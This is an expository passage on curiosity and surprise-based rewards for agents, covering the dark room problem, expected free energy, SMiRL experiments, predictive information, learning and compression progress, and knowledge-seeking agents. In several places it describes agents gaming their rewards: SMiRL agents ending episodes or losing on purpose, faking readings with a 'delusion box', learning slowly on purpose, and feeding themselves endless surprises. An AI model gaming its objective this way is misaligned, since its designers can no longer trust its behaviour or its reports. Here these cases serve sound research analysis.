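Sun and Firestone doubt that such fixed expectations can explain behaviour. One such expectation might be "I drink water when I'm thirsty". If nothing could revise this prediction, a thirsty person could remove the error only by drinking. Yet thirsty people do not drink when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are on a religious fast or hunger strike. Klein points out that they seem to revise the prediction instead. One could add exceptions, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and with enough exceptions the prediction would describe what people do without explaining it.

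Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and he said that people who talk to themselves when alone are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or empty, because one could say it of any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma here. It is doubtful that people predict how long they will stay in rooms. But if theorists may assume any prediction they need, they can say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

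Thornton had made a similar complaint in the 2012 conversation, and Friston accepted part of it. "The tautology here is deliberate", he answered, comparing his principle with adaptive fitness, which also characterises the organisms that exist but is not a mechanism. Being a tautology protects the principle from refutation, but it also means the principle cannot explain why anyone leaves a dark room. That explanation has to come from a more specific theory about which expectations an organism has.

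Expectations alone also seem unable to distinguish what is likely from what is good. Sims quotes Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so improbable for her. A theorist could reply that she has always expected to be rich, but most people would call that a wish, because she would have kept expecting it even though it was false for most of her life.

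Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept much of this description in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). They say that organisms need optimistic predictions, such as the body's expectation of adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. The precision of such a prediction, meaning its weight relative to the senses, determines whether the organism acts on it or revises it to fit the evidence.

Body temperature shows how this could work. Someone expects 37 degrees, but her senses report 35. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the signal, her estimate is 36.8 degrees. She keeps the expectation, and the remaining error makes her shiver or look for a coat. If the signal has nine times the precision of the expectation, her estimate is 35.2 degrees, and she believes that she is cold. The same expectation can thus work as a goal or a belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a hunger striker's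 political commitment has temporarily gained more precision than the signals from the stomach. A child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics and then does badly may lower the precision of that idea, turning it from a goal into an ordinary belief.

This gives the theory a mechanism and explains how a hunger strike is possible. But Sun and Firestone's question now applies to the precisions instead of the predictions. If a theorist infers the hunger striker's precisions from his refusal to eat, those precisions cannot explain the refusal. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that once we specify an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term error, and we can test the result. Their answer is right, provided the expectations come from independent evidence.

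In his letter on the exchange, Klein argues that a theory of motivation must do more than predict behaviour correctly. It must also describe something that a brain could do with its limited space, speed and energy. He compares theories of grammar, which can pick out all the right sentences and still be wrong about how speakers produce them. In an earlier essay, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had asked where the optimistic predictions come from. He argued that it would be a miraculous coincidence if the errors that make us act were mostly about pleasant and useful things, so some other part of the mind must select them.

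Evolution could have selected these expectations, as Friston and his supporters believe, because ancestors with other expectations would have left fewer descendants. But then the expectations come from what helped successful ancestors survive and reproduce, and minimising surprise is only how they affect behaviour. Sims also considers theories in which some actions come directly from seeking rewards. These theories have no dark room problem, but they give up the idea that a single principle explains everything.

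### Expected free energy

Another answer is that organisms leave dark rooms because they are curious. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that curiosity follows from minimising error in the long term. In current versions of Friston's theory, agents choose actions by their expected free energy. Its definition needs a second distribution, $\tilde p(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations that the agent prefers. For one future step it is approximately

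$$G=\mathbf{E}\big[-\log\tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbf{E}\big[D[q(x\mid o)\,\|\,q(x)]\big].$$

The first term is the expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about hidden causes. An agent that minimises $G$ therefore looks for observations that are both preferred and informative. It would turn on the light in a dark room, at least if it did not yet know what the room contained.

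Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the second term does not follow from minimising surprise, although all three also signed the letter with Seth. They extend the definition of free energy to a future observation and call the result the free energy of the future. It is an upper bound on expected surprise, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on present surprise. They then prove that expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so the term that produces curiosity is there because the definition subtracts it.

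An example shows how much difference the subtraction makes. An agent can look at a blank wall, at a card that says whether a hidden lamp is on, or at a coin toss unrelated to the lamp. It considers the lamp equally likely to be on or off. The card and the coin each show one of two symbols. The agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.4 to the wall and 0.3 to each symbol, so it slightly prefers the wall. The table gives the values in bits if the agent's inferences are exact. Lower is better except for information gain. Millidge and colleagues propose the alternative in the last column.

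| What the agent looks at | Free energy of the future | Information gain | Expected free energy | Divergence between predictions and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Card | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Coin | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

An agent that minimises the free energy of the future looks at the wall, while one that minimises expected free energy reads the card, even though reading it brings more surprise relative to the agent's preferences. Expected free energy can be lower than expected surprise, so minimising it does not guarantee that the surprise will be small.

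Millidge and colleagues go further, saying that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. One can write it as the sum of two penalties, one for inaccuracy and one for information gain. In the example, the effect is milder. The card and the coin tie because the card's greater accuracy exactly offsets the penalty for the information it provides. When its inferences are exact, an agent of this kind is indifferent to information in itself and judges options only by how welcome the observations are.

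Their alternative is for the agent to make what it predicts as similar as possible to what it wants, in both observations and hidden causes. This objective contains the same information gain, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so a single quantity can govern both perception and planning. But it also favours uncertain observations, which an agent can get from noise, and in the example this makes the coin as attractive as the card.

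The result concerns a single future step, and the standard derivation treats steps as independent, so it does not rule out exploration by surprise minimisers. An agent that minimises total surprise can gain from information that helps it choose what to observe next, just as the prediction-seeking agent read a card to reduce its later errors. Millidge and colleagues expect that a full account of exploration will have to model how the steps are connected. Exploration that only serves to reduce surprise ends once the agent has found a predictable place that satisfies its preferences, whereas the information term in expected free energy rewards learning for its own sake.

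Seth and colleagues judge the principle by the testable hypotheses it leads to, rather than by a proof. These include hypotheses from models of expected free energy.

### A working surprise minimiser

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with surprise as the only objective. During each episode, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has been in so far. Its reward at time $t$ is the log probability that this distribution gave to the new state,

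$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

where θ stands for the fitted parameters. The agent also receives these parameters as part of its input, so it can take into account that its present actions will change what counts as familiar later.

In their version of Tetris, the board is 4 by 10 squares, and the distribution records how often each square has been full. If a square was full in one of the last ten boards, finding it full again gives a reward of log₂ 0.1, or −3.32 bits, and finding it empty gives −0.15 bits. The total reward is the sum over all squares. New pieces keep falling, and the agent can keep the board familiar only by completing rows, which then disappear.

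This is a simpler kind of prediction than Ring and Orseau's. The distribution records how often states occur but not in what order. A lamp that alternates between on and off would give this agent about one bit of surprise per step indefinitely, while a Bayes mixture would soon predict it perfectly. The agent therefore seeks states that repeat and gets no reward for finding a law that explains how they change.

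After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost. It did as well as an agent rewarded directly for not losing. Two novelty-seeking methods got worse over time because they created increasingly varied piles of blocks. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both, which made their falls more varied.

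Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because things go wrong in them when the agent does nothing useful. To measure this, they compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with the entropy for an agent acting at random. The table shows each agent's entropy minus the random agent's, so a negative number means the agent visited a less varied set of states.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent |
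|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, taking cover | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 |

In the first three games, random play produces about as much variety as deliberate novelty-seeking, and reducing that variety takes skill. In Berzerk, a random agent sees little that is new, so there is hardly any disorder to reduce. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their method to do badly on most Atari games. River Raid is odder, because the surprise minimiser ended up with more variety than random play. On the whole, the results are as much evidence for the dark room objection as against it, since the agent did something interesting where the environment had no dark room.

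The agent also found a way to reduce surprise that the researchers had not intended. In Doom it learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting state. In Tetris it stacked pieces into a single tower and lost quickly. Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom player invulnerable during training and let Tetris episodes continue on a fresh board after a loss. The log probability of a Tetris board is never positive, so an agent that can stop the game avoids further penalties. An agent that minimises total surprise would have the same reason to die if it could. The problem did not arise with the humanoid, which had episodes of fixed length and still learned to avoid falling from the cliff and the pedestal.

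In another task relevant to the dispute about curiosity, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house with a safe room at the far end, and the doors are in different places each time. The best policy for minimising long-run surprise is to search for the doors, which raises surprise at first but greatly lowers it later. The agent learned this policy only when Berseth and colleagues added a form of curiosity to its training, a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been.

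They also gave the agent something like the innate expectations in Friston's reply. Before a game of Tetris, they filled the agent's record of past states with a board pattern, such as a checkerboard. The agent then arranged the falling pieces to resemble that pattern, although it received no reward for doing so. Built-in expectations can evidently guide behaviour as goals do. But the researchers had to choose the checkerboard, and the aim of reducing surprise did not favour it over other patterns.

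Low surprise can also serve as a secondary reward when the main task involves avoiding accidents. Berseth and colleagues found that it helped a humanoid learn to walk faster and with fewer falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it with a weight of 0.12 to the reward of a simulated energy management system, and energy use became steadier. In these cases the main reward keeps the agent from settling for a dark room.

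### Choosing between more surprise and less

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes an agent that chooses in each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It chooses with a bandit algorithm, which mostly repeats the option that has worked best but sometimes tries the other. Two earlier methods, from 2021 and 2022, alternated between these aims after fixed periods.

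Without a task reward, what "worked best" is judged by a score: the difference between the entropy (variety) of the states in an episode and that of a random agent, divided by the random agent's entropy. If a random agent has an entropy of 10, an episode with an entropy of 4 scores 0.6 and one with an entropy of 13 scores 0.3, so this agent would mostly avoid surprise. The rationale is that a large difference in either direction shows control over the environment.

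In a maze where nothing moved, the agent that only minimised surprise stood still, as in the dark room problem. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise there and found the exit. In Tetris, it learned to avoid surprise and survived. On a large map where butterflies flew about at random, it again avoided surprise, this time by catching more than half of them.

The results were less consistent in games that Hugessen and colleagues had not designed for the purpose. In a simplified version of Freeway, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's points. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the agents trained on points produced about as much variety as random play, so control over surprise is a poor guide to winning.

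The measure also depends on what a random agent does. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with butterflies, even a random agent caught many of them, so catching them all would have made little difference to the variety of states. The adaptive agent learned to avoid them. Its objective still gave it no reason to care about butterflies or to understand how they move. Other proposals change the reward itself, for example to predictive information, which a constant room does not provide.

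## Rewards for structure and for progress in prediction

An agent that maximises accuracy or minimises surprise does well in a room where nothing changes, because all its predictions there come true. Researchers have proposed two changes to the objective that would give the agent no reward for staying in the room. The first rewards it for sequences of observations in which earlier ones help predict later ones, and the second rewards it for getting better at prediction.

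### Predictive information

The predictive information of a sequence is the mutual information between its past and its future, or the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, write it as

$$I(\text{past};\text{future})=H(\text{future})-H(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

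where $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of an observer who knows the true probabilities. The difference is large only if the future could turn out in many ways and the past indicates which of them will happen.

The table applies this to the next ten readings of a lamp. The observer knows how the lamp works but not where in its cycle it started. All values are in bits.

| Lamp | Uncertainty without the past | Uncertainty given the past | Predictive information |
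|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin each minute | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| On with probability 0.7 each minute | 8.81 | 8.81 | 0 |
| Keeps its state with probability 0.9, otherwise switches | 5.22 | 4.69 | 0.53 |
| On and off in turn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off in every sixth minute | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |

The constant lamp and the coin both score 0, the lamp because there is no uncertainty about its future and the coin because its past doesn't reduce that uncertainty. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* makes the same point about a biased coin. A sequence that repeats every $P$ steps scores log₂ $P$, as Feldman and Crutchfield explain in *Synchronizing to Periodicity*. The alternating lamp therefore scores 1 bit, but it would score 0 if the observer already knew whether it is on in odd or even minutes.

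Predictive information does not measure how complex a regularity is. A lamp that repeats a random list of 1,024 states scores 10 bits, and so does one that turns off for one minute every 1,024 minutes. The list takes about 1,000 bits to describe, far more than the second lamp's rule. Feldman and Crutchfield note that all sequences with the same period have the same predictive information, even if some are more confusing than others. For example, an observer needs 2.67 readings on average to work out its position in one six-step pattern and 3.33 in another.

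An agent that can act may also create predictive information instead of finding it. For example, it could use a light switch to blink a lamp in a long cycle, or use a delusion box to get the same readings without changing the lamp. This objective therefore makes constant readings less attractive, but the agent still has an incentive to falsify its readings.

### Robots driven by predictive information

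In 2008, members of the same research group measured the predictive information in the sensor readings of a two-wheeled robot that drove round an arena with obstacles. Predictive information was highest when the robot explored the arena and responded to what it met. This fits the definition, since predictive information is low if the readings barely change, as when the robot stands still, or if they change unpredictably, as when it moves at random.

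Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) then used predictive information as the objective for chains of connected robots. Each robot had its own controller, and the robots could influence one another only by pushing and pulling. When each controller maximised the predictive information of its own wheels, the chain moved in a more coordinated way.

Martius and colleagues extended the method to robots whose behaviour keeps changing, so that no stable long-run probabilities exist. They measure the information that one reading provides about the next within a short window, starting from a known reading two steps earlier. With a single sensor, the calculation is simple. Suppose each prediction has a random error with variance σ², and a small change in one reading produces a change $L$ times as large in the next. Two steps after the known reading, the uncertainty comes from the latest error and from $L$ times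 the previous one, so its variance is σ²(1 + $L$²). Someone who has seen the reading in between is left with only the latest error, σ². The predictive information is therefore

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2(1+L^2)\ \text{bits}.$$

The predictive information is 0 if $L$ is 0, half a bit if $L$ is 1, and 1.66 bits if $L$ is 3. The robot increases it by amplifying small disturbances, which makes its current behaviour less stable. In a simulation with a single artificial neuron, the predictive information rose until the neuron's state became unstable and jumped to the opposite state, and then the process began again. Such a system never settles, even in the state with the highest predictive information.

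Martius and colleagues tested this on a simulated ring-shaped robot with 18 joints, each controlled by a separate neuron. Rolling was not trivial, because the motors were too weak to hold the ring in a wheel shape. The robot hardly moved with fixed controllers. When the controllers adjusted themselves fast enough to increase predictive information, it rolled along the ground, climbed over obstacles and reversed at walls. It stopped when the researchers switched the adjustment off.

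They also placed a simulated humanoid with 17 joints on flat ground, on a bungee rope, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. They simulated it for 40 minutes in each place from each of three slightly different starting poses, and compared the controllers' settings at every second of the runs. On average, the settings differed less between runs in the same place than between runs in different places, so the robot's surroundings had shaped its behaviour. Over short periods its movements were simple and coordinated, but over longer ones it moved in many different ways.

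These results are impressive for a reward that specifies neither walking nor rolling, but we can learn little about theories from them. The robot's predictive model was linear and crude, but made up for this by adapting very quickly. Martius and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for the changes in the controller, because "actually nothing is learnt". They also dropped the term for unpredictable noise from the rule that adjusts the controller, assuming that the controller does not affect the noise. The rule therefore pushed the robots only towards variety, and keeping their movements predictable was left to the simplicity of the controllers.

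*The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) states that predictive information should rise as a robot learns to behave well in a complex world, but expresses doubt that maximising it will make a robot behave well. In 2012, Susanne Still and Doina Precup proposed that a learner should choose actions for their predictive power as well as the reward they bring.

Another limitation is that a familiar cycle has as much predictive information as a new one. The agent can watch the same blinking lamp forever without its reward falling, so it has no reason to move on to something it does not understand.

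### Prediction error and the noisy television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors will move on from a lamp once it has learned to predict it, because the lamp no longer produces errors. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) traces this idea to papers Schmidhuber published in 1990 and 1991. Rewarding errors reverses the objective of a prediction-maximising agent, but it is still meant to improve prediction, because the agent collects the data its predictor gets wrong.

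Some prediction errors remain however much an agent learns. Once an agent knows the true probabilities, its average surprise equals the entropy of what it observes. That entropy is 0 for a lamp that never changes and 1 bit per reading for a fair coin, so an agent rewarded for surprise will end up watching the coin. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after the usual example of a television that shows only static. Every frame is surprising because the earlier frames don't help the agent predict it.

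Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement in predictions instead, which is called learning progress. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he tested the idea in small simulated worlds with just over 100 states and compared it with exploring at random.

The three rooms from the discussion of the prediction-seeking agent show how the rewards differ. In the pattern room, the lamp repeats one of 64 equally likely six-step sequences. The table assumes 100 readings.

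| Reward | Constant room | Pattern room | Coin room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 100 | 97 | 50 |
| Total surprise, in bits | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| Fall in surprise per reading from first to last, in bits | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last reward favours the pattern room. This reward also stops once the agent knows the pattern, so the agent has a reason to look for another one.

### Measuring progress by region

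Comparing an agent's latest errors with its earlier ones is not enough to measure progress. An agent that walks from the coin room to the constant room sees its error rate fall from 50 per cent to zero, although it has learned nothing. If that fall counted as progress, the agent could earn reward repeatedly by walking back and forth between the rooms.

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner divided a robot's possible situations into regions and measured its progress in prediction separately in each. Suppose a robot can look at a wall, watch a coin being tossed or push a ball. Its average error with the ball is 0.40 over the first 100 attempts and 0.15 over the next 100, which is progress of 0.25. Its error stays at 0 for the wall and at about 0.50 for the coin, so it makes no progress with either. The robot therefore mostly pushes the ball until its error there stops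 falling. In *Subjective functions* (2025), Gershman credits this work with the insight that improvement is a better reward than current performance, because an agent rewarded for current performance can get stuck in unpredictable situations.

Progress is hard to measure accurately. When the robot guesses flips of a fair coin, its error rate over 100 guesses has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of 0.07, so about a quarter of the time the robot will appear to have improved by more than 0.05. These false gains cancel out in the long run if the robot also counts apparent losses. If it counts only gains, the coin becomes a permanent source of reward and the noisy television problem returns. Averaging over more guesses reduces the noise, but the robot then takes longer to detect that it has stopped learning.

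Gershman names noisy errors in sensory data as the main challenge for this approach, and says that Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in 2017 by predicting actions instead. They trained a network to infer which action the agent took from what it saw before and after. A television that flickers by itself gives no information about the action, so the network isn't trained to represent the flicker, and the agent isn't rewarded for failing to predict it.

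This protection is weaker if the agent has the remote control. Suppose pressing a button always replaces the picture with a random new one. A change of picture then reveals that the agent pressed the button. The network needs to represent only that the picture changed, but if it represents anything more about the new picture, the agent can produce prediction errors at will by pressing the button.

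### Compression progress

Learning progress depends on what counts as an improvement. A table that lists a lamp's past states, for example, removes all surprise at the old record but doesn't help to predict the next minute. Compression progress excludes this case by including the size of the model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define it as the reduction in the number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with the model's help. For a model $M$ of length ℓ($M$) and a history $h$, that number is

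$$C(M,h)=\ell(M)-\log_2 P_M(h).$$

If the agent has the model $M_t$ when a new observation extends its history to $h_{t+1}$, and then improves the model to $M_{t+1}$, its reward is

$$r_{t+1}=C(M_t,h_{t+1})-C(M_{t+1},h_{t+1}).$$

Both terms use the same history, so the agent does not lose reward just because its record grows. If an agent treats the earlier lamp, which goes off every seventh minute, as a coin, it needs 1,000 bits to describe 1,000 minutes. If it then finds the 50-bit rule, it gets a reward of 950 bits. It gets no reward for switching to the table of past states, which moves the same 1,000 bits from the data into the model. It also gets no reward for observing a real coin, because no model shortens the record.

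Adding up the rewards gives a simple result. Each new observation adds its surprise to the length of the description, and each improvement of the model takes away the reward. Therefore

$$\text{total reward}=\text{total surprise}-\text{growth in the length of the description}.$$

The agent does best with observations that surprise it when they arrive and that it can later explain.

The reward for a discovery therefore also depends on how late the agent makes it. An agent that finds the 50-bit rule after 60 minutes has had 60 bits of surprise and earns 10 bits. One that takes 1,000 minutes earns 950 bits for the same rule. Solomonoff's predictor earns nothing, because it only updates the weights inside one fixed mixture, so the old and new descriptions always have the same length. An ideal predictor could therefore not be curious in this sense, since only agents that need time to find regularities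 in data they already have can make compression progress.

### Is science the pursuit of compression progress?

In 2009 Schmidhuber argued that progress in compressing data drives science. The claim is attractive partly because it explains why scientists lose interest in a solved problem and see no point in recording coin tosses. It also gives a reason to unify theories. In the earlier example of ten lamps, replacing ten rules with one common rule shortens the description from 500 bits to about 80, so the reward is about 420 bits.

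Rewarding progress also gives the agent a reason, which the prediction-seeking agent lacked, to watch a rocket or a passing star instead of an easily predicted orbit. In the earlier example, the program that fits ellipses takes 200 bits and the one that calculates forces takes 300. Each unusual motion takes 10 more bits to describe with the ellipse program than with the force program. If an agent that knows only the ellipse program watches 100 such motions, its description takes 1,200 bits, not counting what the two programs have in common. When it discovers the force program, this falls to 300, and it earns 900. If it had watched only ordinary orbits, it would have lost 100 by switching. A progress-seeking agent therefore has a reason to look for cases where its present theory fails, provided it expects to find a better theory.

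But an agent can earn the same reward without learning anything about nature. Suppose a machine expands a 20-bit seed into 1,000 lamp states that look like coin tosses. The agent knows how the machine works, but it can't test the million or so possible seeds while the lamp is changing. Afterwards it tries them all, finds the right one, and replaces the 1,000 bits with the 20-bit seed. It earns 980 bits, slightly more than for discovering the force program, and it can do the same each time the machine gets a new seed.

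The reward also undervalues some of what scientists do. An experiment that confirms an accepted theory brings almost no compression progress, even if the theory might well have failed. An observation that contradicts a theory brings none until somebody explains it. Scientists may value anomalies because they expect progress from them later, but a reward that accounted for this would depend on a forecast of progress, and the formula above measures only progress that the agent has already made.

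Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to all measures of this type because an agent has to decide what to study before studying it, but can calculate its progress only afterwards. Learning to forecast progress is also difficult, because things stop being interesting as the agent learns, each measurement may require a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which of many observations caused an improvement.

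They therefore ask whether past progress on a piece of data indicates future progress. They prove that as an agent searches for shorter descriptions of the data with more and more computing time, the probability of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three simple kinds of computer, one of them a cellular automaton, agreed with the theory. An agent that relied on this result would soon give up on a noisy television. It would also give up on the machine with the hidden seed, where nothing shortens the description until the agent finds the seed, and on any law of nature that offers no partial success before it is discovered. The result implies that such cases are rare among data from randomly chosen programs, but not that they are rare in science.

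### Better than expected

Gershman proposes another way to keep an agent from settling down. His agent chooses its own goals, and the errors that matter are errors in predicting reward rather than observations. Once the agent has chosen a goal, reaching it gives a reward of 1. Let $V$ be the total reward the agent will actually receive on average, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\hat V$ be its own estimate of that total. At each step the prediction error is

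$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward received, $s_t$ the agent's situation and γ the discount for waiting one step. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. In the discounted sum of all future errors, each estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first. The expected prediction error is therefore

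$$U=V-\hat V.$$

The agent pursues goals that it currently underrates. Here are five goals with invented values, ignoring the discount.

| Goal | Actual value | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button it has mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reach a shelf it is learning to reach | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jump onto a roof | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
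| Open a jammed drawer that it thinks is easy | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

The agent chooses the shelf until it has learned to estimate its chances there, then chooses something else. The coin toss doesn't attract it, because the good and bad surprises cancel out. If the agent were rewarded for the size of its errors regardless of sign, the coin toss would earn it 0.5 every time.

The sign also makes the agent avoid the drawer, because trying it would bring bad news. Gershman counts this in favour of the theory as psychology, since people behave similarly. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid the genetic test. But this avoidance is a defect in an agent that is supposed to find out what is true. A scientist with this reward would test the ideas she underrated and avoid testing the ones she overrated.

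If the agent knew that its estimate for the shelf was 0.4 too low, it could raise the estimate, and the expected error would disappear. Gershman therefore assumes that the estimate stays fixed or changes only slowly while the agent calculates its errors, and that the agent can anticipate which goals will bring good surprises. It is unclear how the agent would do this, and he says that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

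An agent that sets its own goals would gain nothing here by finding everything rewarding, because it would then expect a reward everywhere and never be pleasantly surprised. It might still cheat by learning slowly on purpose, so that the same success kept surprising it. Gershman guards against this by mixing the expected prediction error with ordinary value, so that slow learning reduces the agent's reward, but an agent that maximises the expected prediction error alone lacks this protection.

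Some of the evidence Gershman cites comes from children's play. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds could fetch a pencil within easy reach or one they had to jump for. Most of those told to get a pencil took the easy one, while those invited to play tended to jump. In another, children told to fetch some stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable outcomes because they learn more about their own abilities that way. Learning progress would explain the choices equally well, and other experiments have found that adults and children prefer tasks at which they are improving.

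### Six rewards compared

Studies of curiosity typically use a single fixed environment, so their results may not hold in others. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with six different rewards in each of many generated environments. Each environment has 100 states, arranged in rooms and corridors. Some rooms are easy to enter and hard to leave ("sinks"), some have exits to many distant places ("sources"), and in some the agent's actions take it to a random neighbouring state. The agents start without a map, count the outcomes of each action, and plan with probabilities estimated from those counts.

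The table shows what each reward is given for and where agents with that reward went in environments with one room of each kind and one ordinary room.

| Reward | What earns it | Where the agent spent its time |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Rarely visited states | Almost evenly everywhere |
| Surprise | Outcomes the agent thought improbable | Mostly the random room, once it had learned enough |
| Information gain | Large changes to the agent's model | Many places, then wherever random actions led |
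| Empowerment | States with many options whose results it can predict | Places it already knew, usually the sink |
| Maximum occupancy | Improbable outcomes and varied actions | Much like surprise, but closer to random behaviour |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | States that are hard to reach from elsewhere | Almost evenly everywhere, but more slowly than with novelty |

The surprise-seeking agents thus ended up in the random room, the equivalent of the noisy television, as expected from the entropy argument. Over 2,000 steps, they were still among the best at discovering new states and building an accurate model. The room harmed them only on the third measure, how evenly they visited all states.

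The noise did so little damage because untried actions attracted the agent more than noise did until few of them remained. An agent that has never tried an action gives each of the 100 possible results a probability of 1/100, so the first result brings 6.6 bits of surprise. A random move to one of four neighbours brings only 2 bits, however often the agent repeats it. A real television would reverse the comparison, because a screen of random pixels is far more surprising than what is behind an unopened door. The experiment shows that surprise can be a good guide when the noise is mild, but it doesn't test the strong noise that worries people who work with images.

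No reward was best in every environment. In one set of environments, novelty was among the best rewards when most states lay in a single line. When the line became a branching tree, novelty was among the worst for discovery and model accuracy, because the agents sometimes went to rarely visited states instead of trying unknown actions and missed whole branches. In environments with sinks, novelty-seeking agents had an advantage because agents that aimed to try every action kept falling into the sinks.

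Empowerment did badly for a different reason. An agent cannot predict the results of actions it has not tried, so unknown places seem to offer it no control, and it stays where it is. When Gruaz and colleagues gave the agent the true probabilities of each action's results from the start, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options. Previous work on empowerment had usually assumed that the agent already knew these probabilities.

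In another 135 types of environment, a combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. It also did well when the researchers hid an external reward for the agent to find. However, these agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently, and Gruaz and colleagues leave open whether the ranking would hold for agents with more limited abilities. They did not test learning progress, but information gain has the same main advantage, which is that it falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn.

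They also calculated all six rewards along the path of an agent that moved at random. While that agent was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, because an untried action produces a lot of both. Rewarding error is therefore hard to distinguish from rewarding learning until the only errors left are ones that no learner could remove.

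## Knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent receives reward for ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Ring and Orseau define such an agent alongside their prediction-seeking agent and call it "in many ways the opposite", because it learns most when its expectations are wrong. The two agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

### Minus the weight of the history

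The utility of a history $h$ is minus the total starting weight of the programs consistent with it:

$$u(h)=-\rho(h)=-\sum_{q\text{ consistent with }h}\rho(q).$$

Before the agent has observed anything, every program is consistent with the history, so if the weights add up to 1, the utility is −1. Each observation that contradicts some programs brings the utility closer to 0.

In the earlier mixture, a lamp is always on (weight 1/2), alternates (1/4) or follows a fair coin (1/4). The readings "on, on, on" leave a total weight of 0.531, so their utility is −0.531. The readings "on, off, on" have a higher utility, −0.281, because they rule out the hypothesis with the most weight, that the lamp is always on.

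The horizon function counts utility only at a single moment, *m* steps ahead. The weight of a history already reflects everything the agent has observed up to that point, so adding the utilities of the intermediate steps would count the same knowledge repeatedly. With Solomonoff's prior, the agent tries to end up in a history that only long programs can reproduce. As Ring and Orseau put it, the agent maximises the Kolmogorov complexity of its knowledge about the environment.

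### Why the delusion box does not help

Ring and Orseau argue in their Statement 4 that the variant of this agent that knows the true environment will not consistently use a delusion box. Suppose, as before, that the true environment has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and that all programs with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰. If the agent sets the box to show a constant "on", every program with a working box predicts that reading. The weight of the history therefore stays at 2⁻¹⁰ or more, and the utility can never rise above about −0.001. With the box off, real readings can reduce the weight towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent chooses the plan with the higher utility, however small the difference.

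The word "consistently" matters because an agent that does not yet know whether it has a box can learn something by trying it. A successful trial is evidence against the programs without a box. Once the agent knows what the box does, it learns nothing more from using it.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the AI safety institute MIRI, Orseau explains the idea more simply, saying that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspects that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking.

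This argument relies on the agent having unlimited computing power. A real agent, with limited time to compute, could set the box to show the digits of π from the trillionth place onwards. Each digit would surprise it, whereas an ideal agent would already have worked them out. The box could therefore give the real agent endless surprises that reveal nothing about the world outside.

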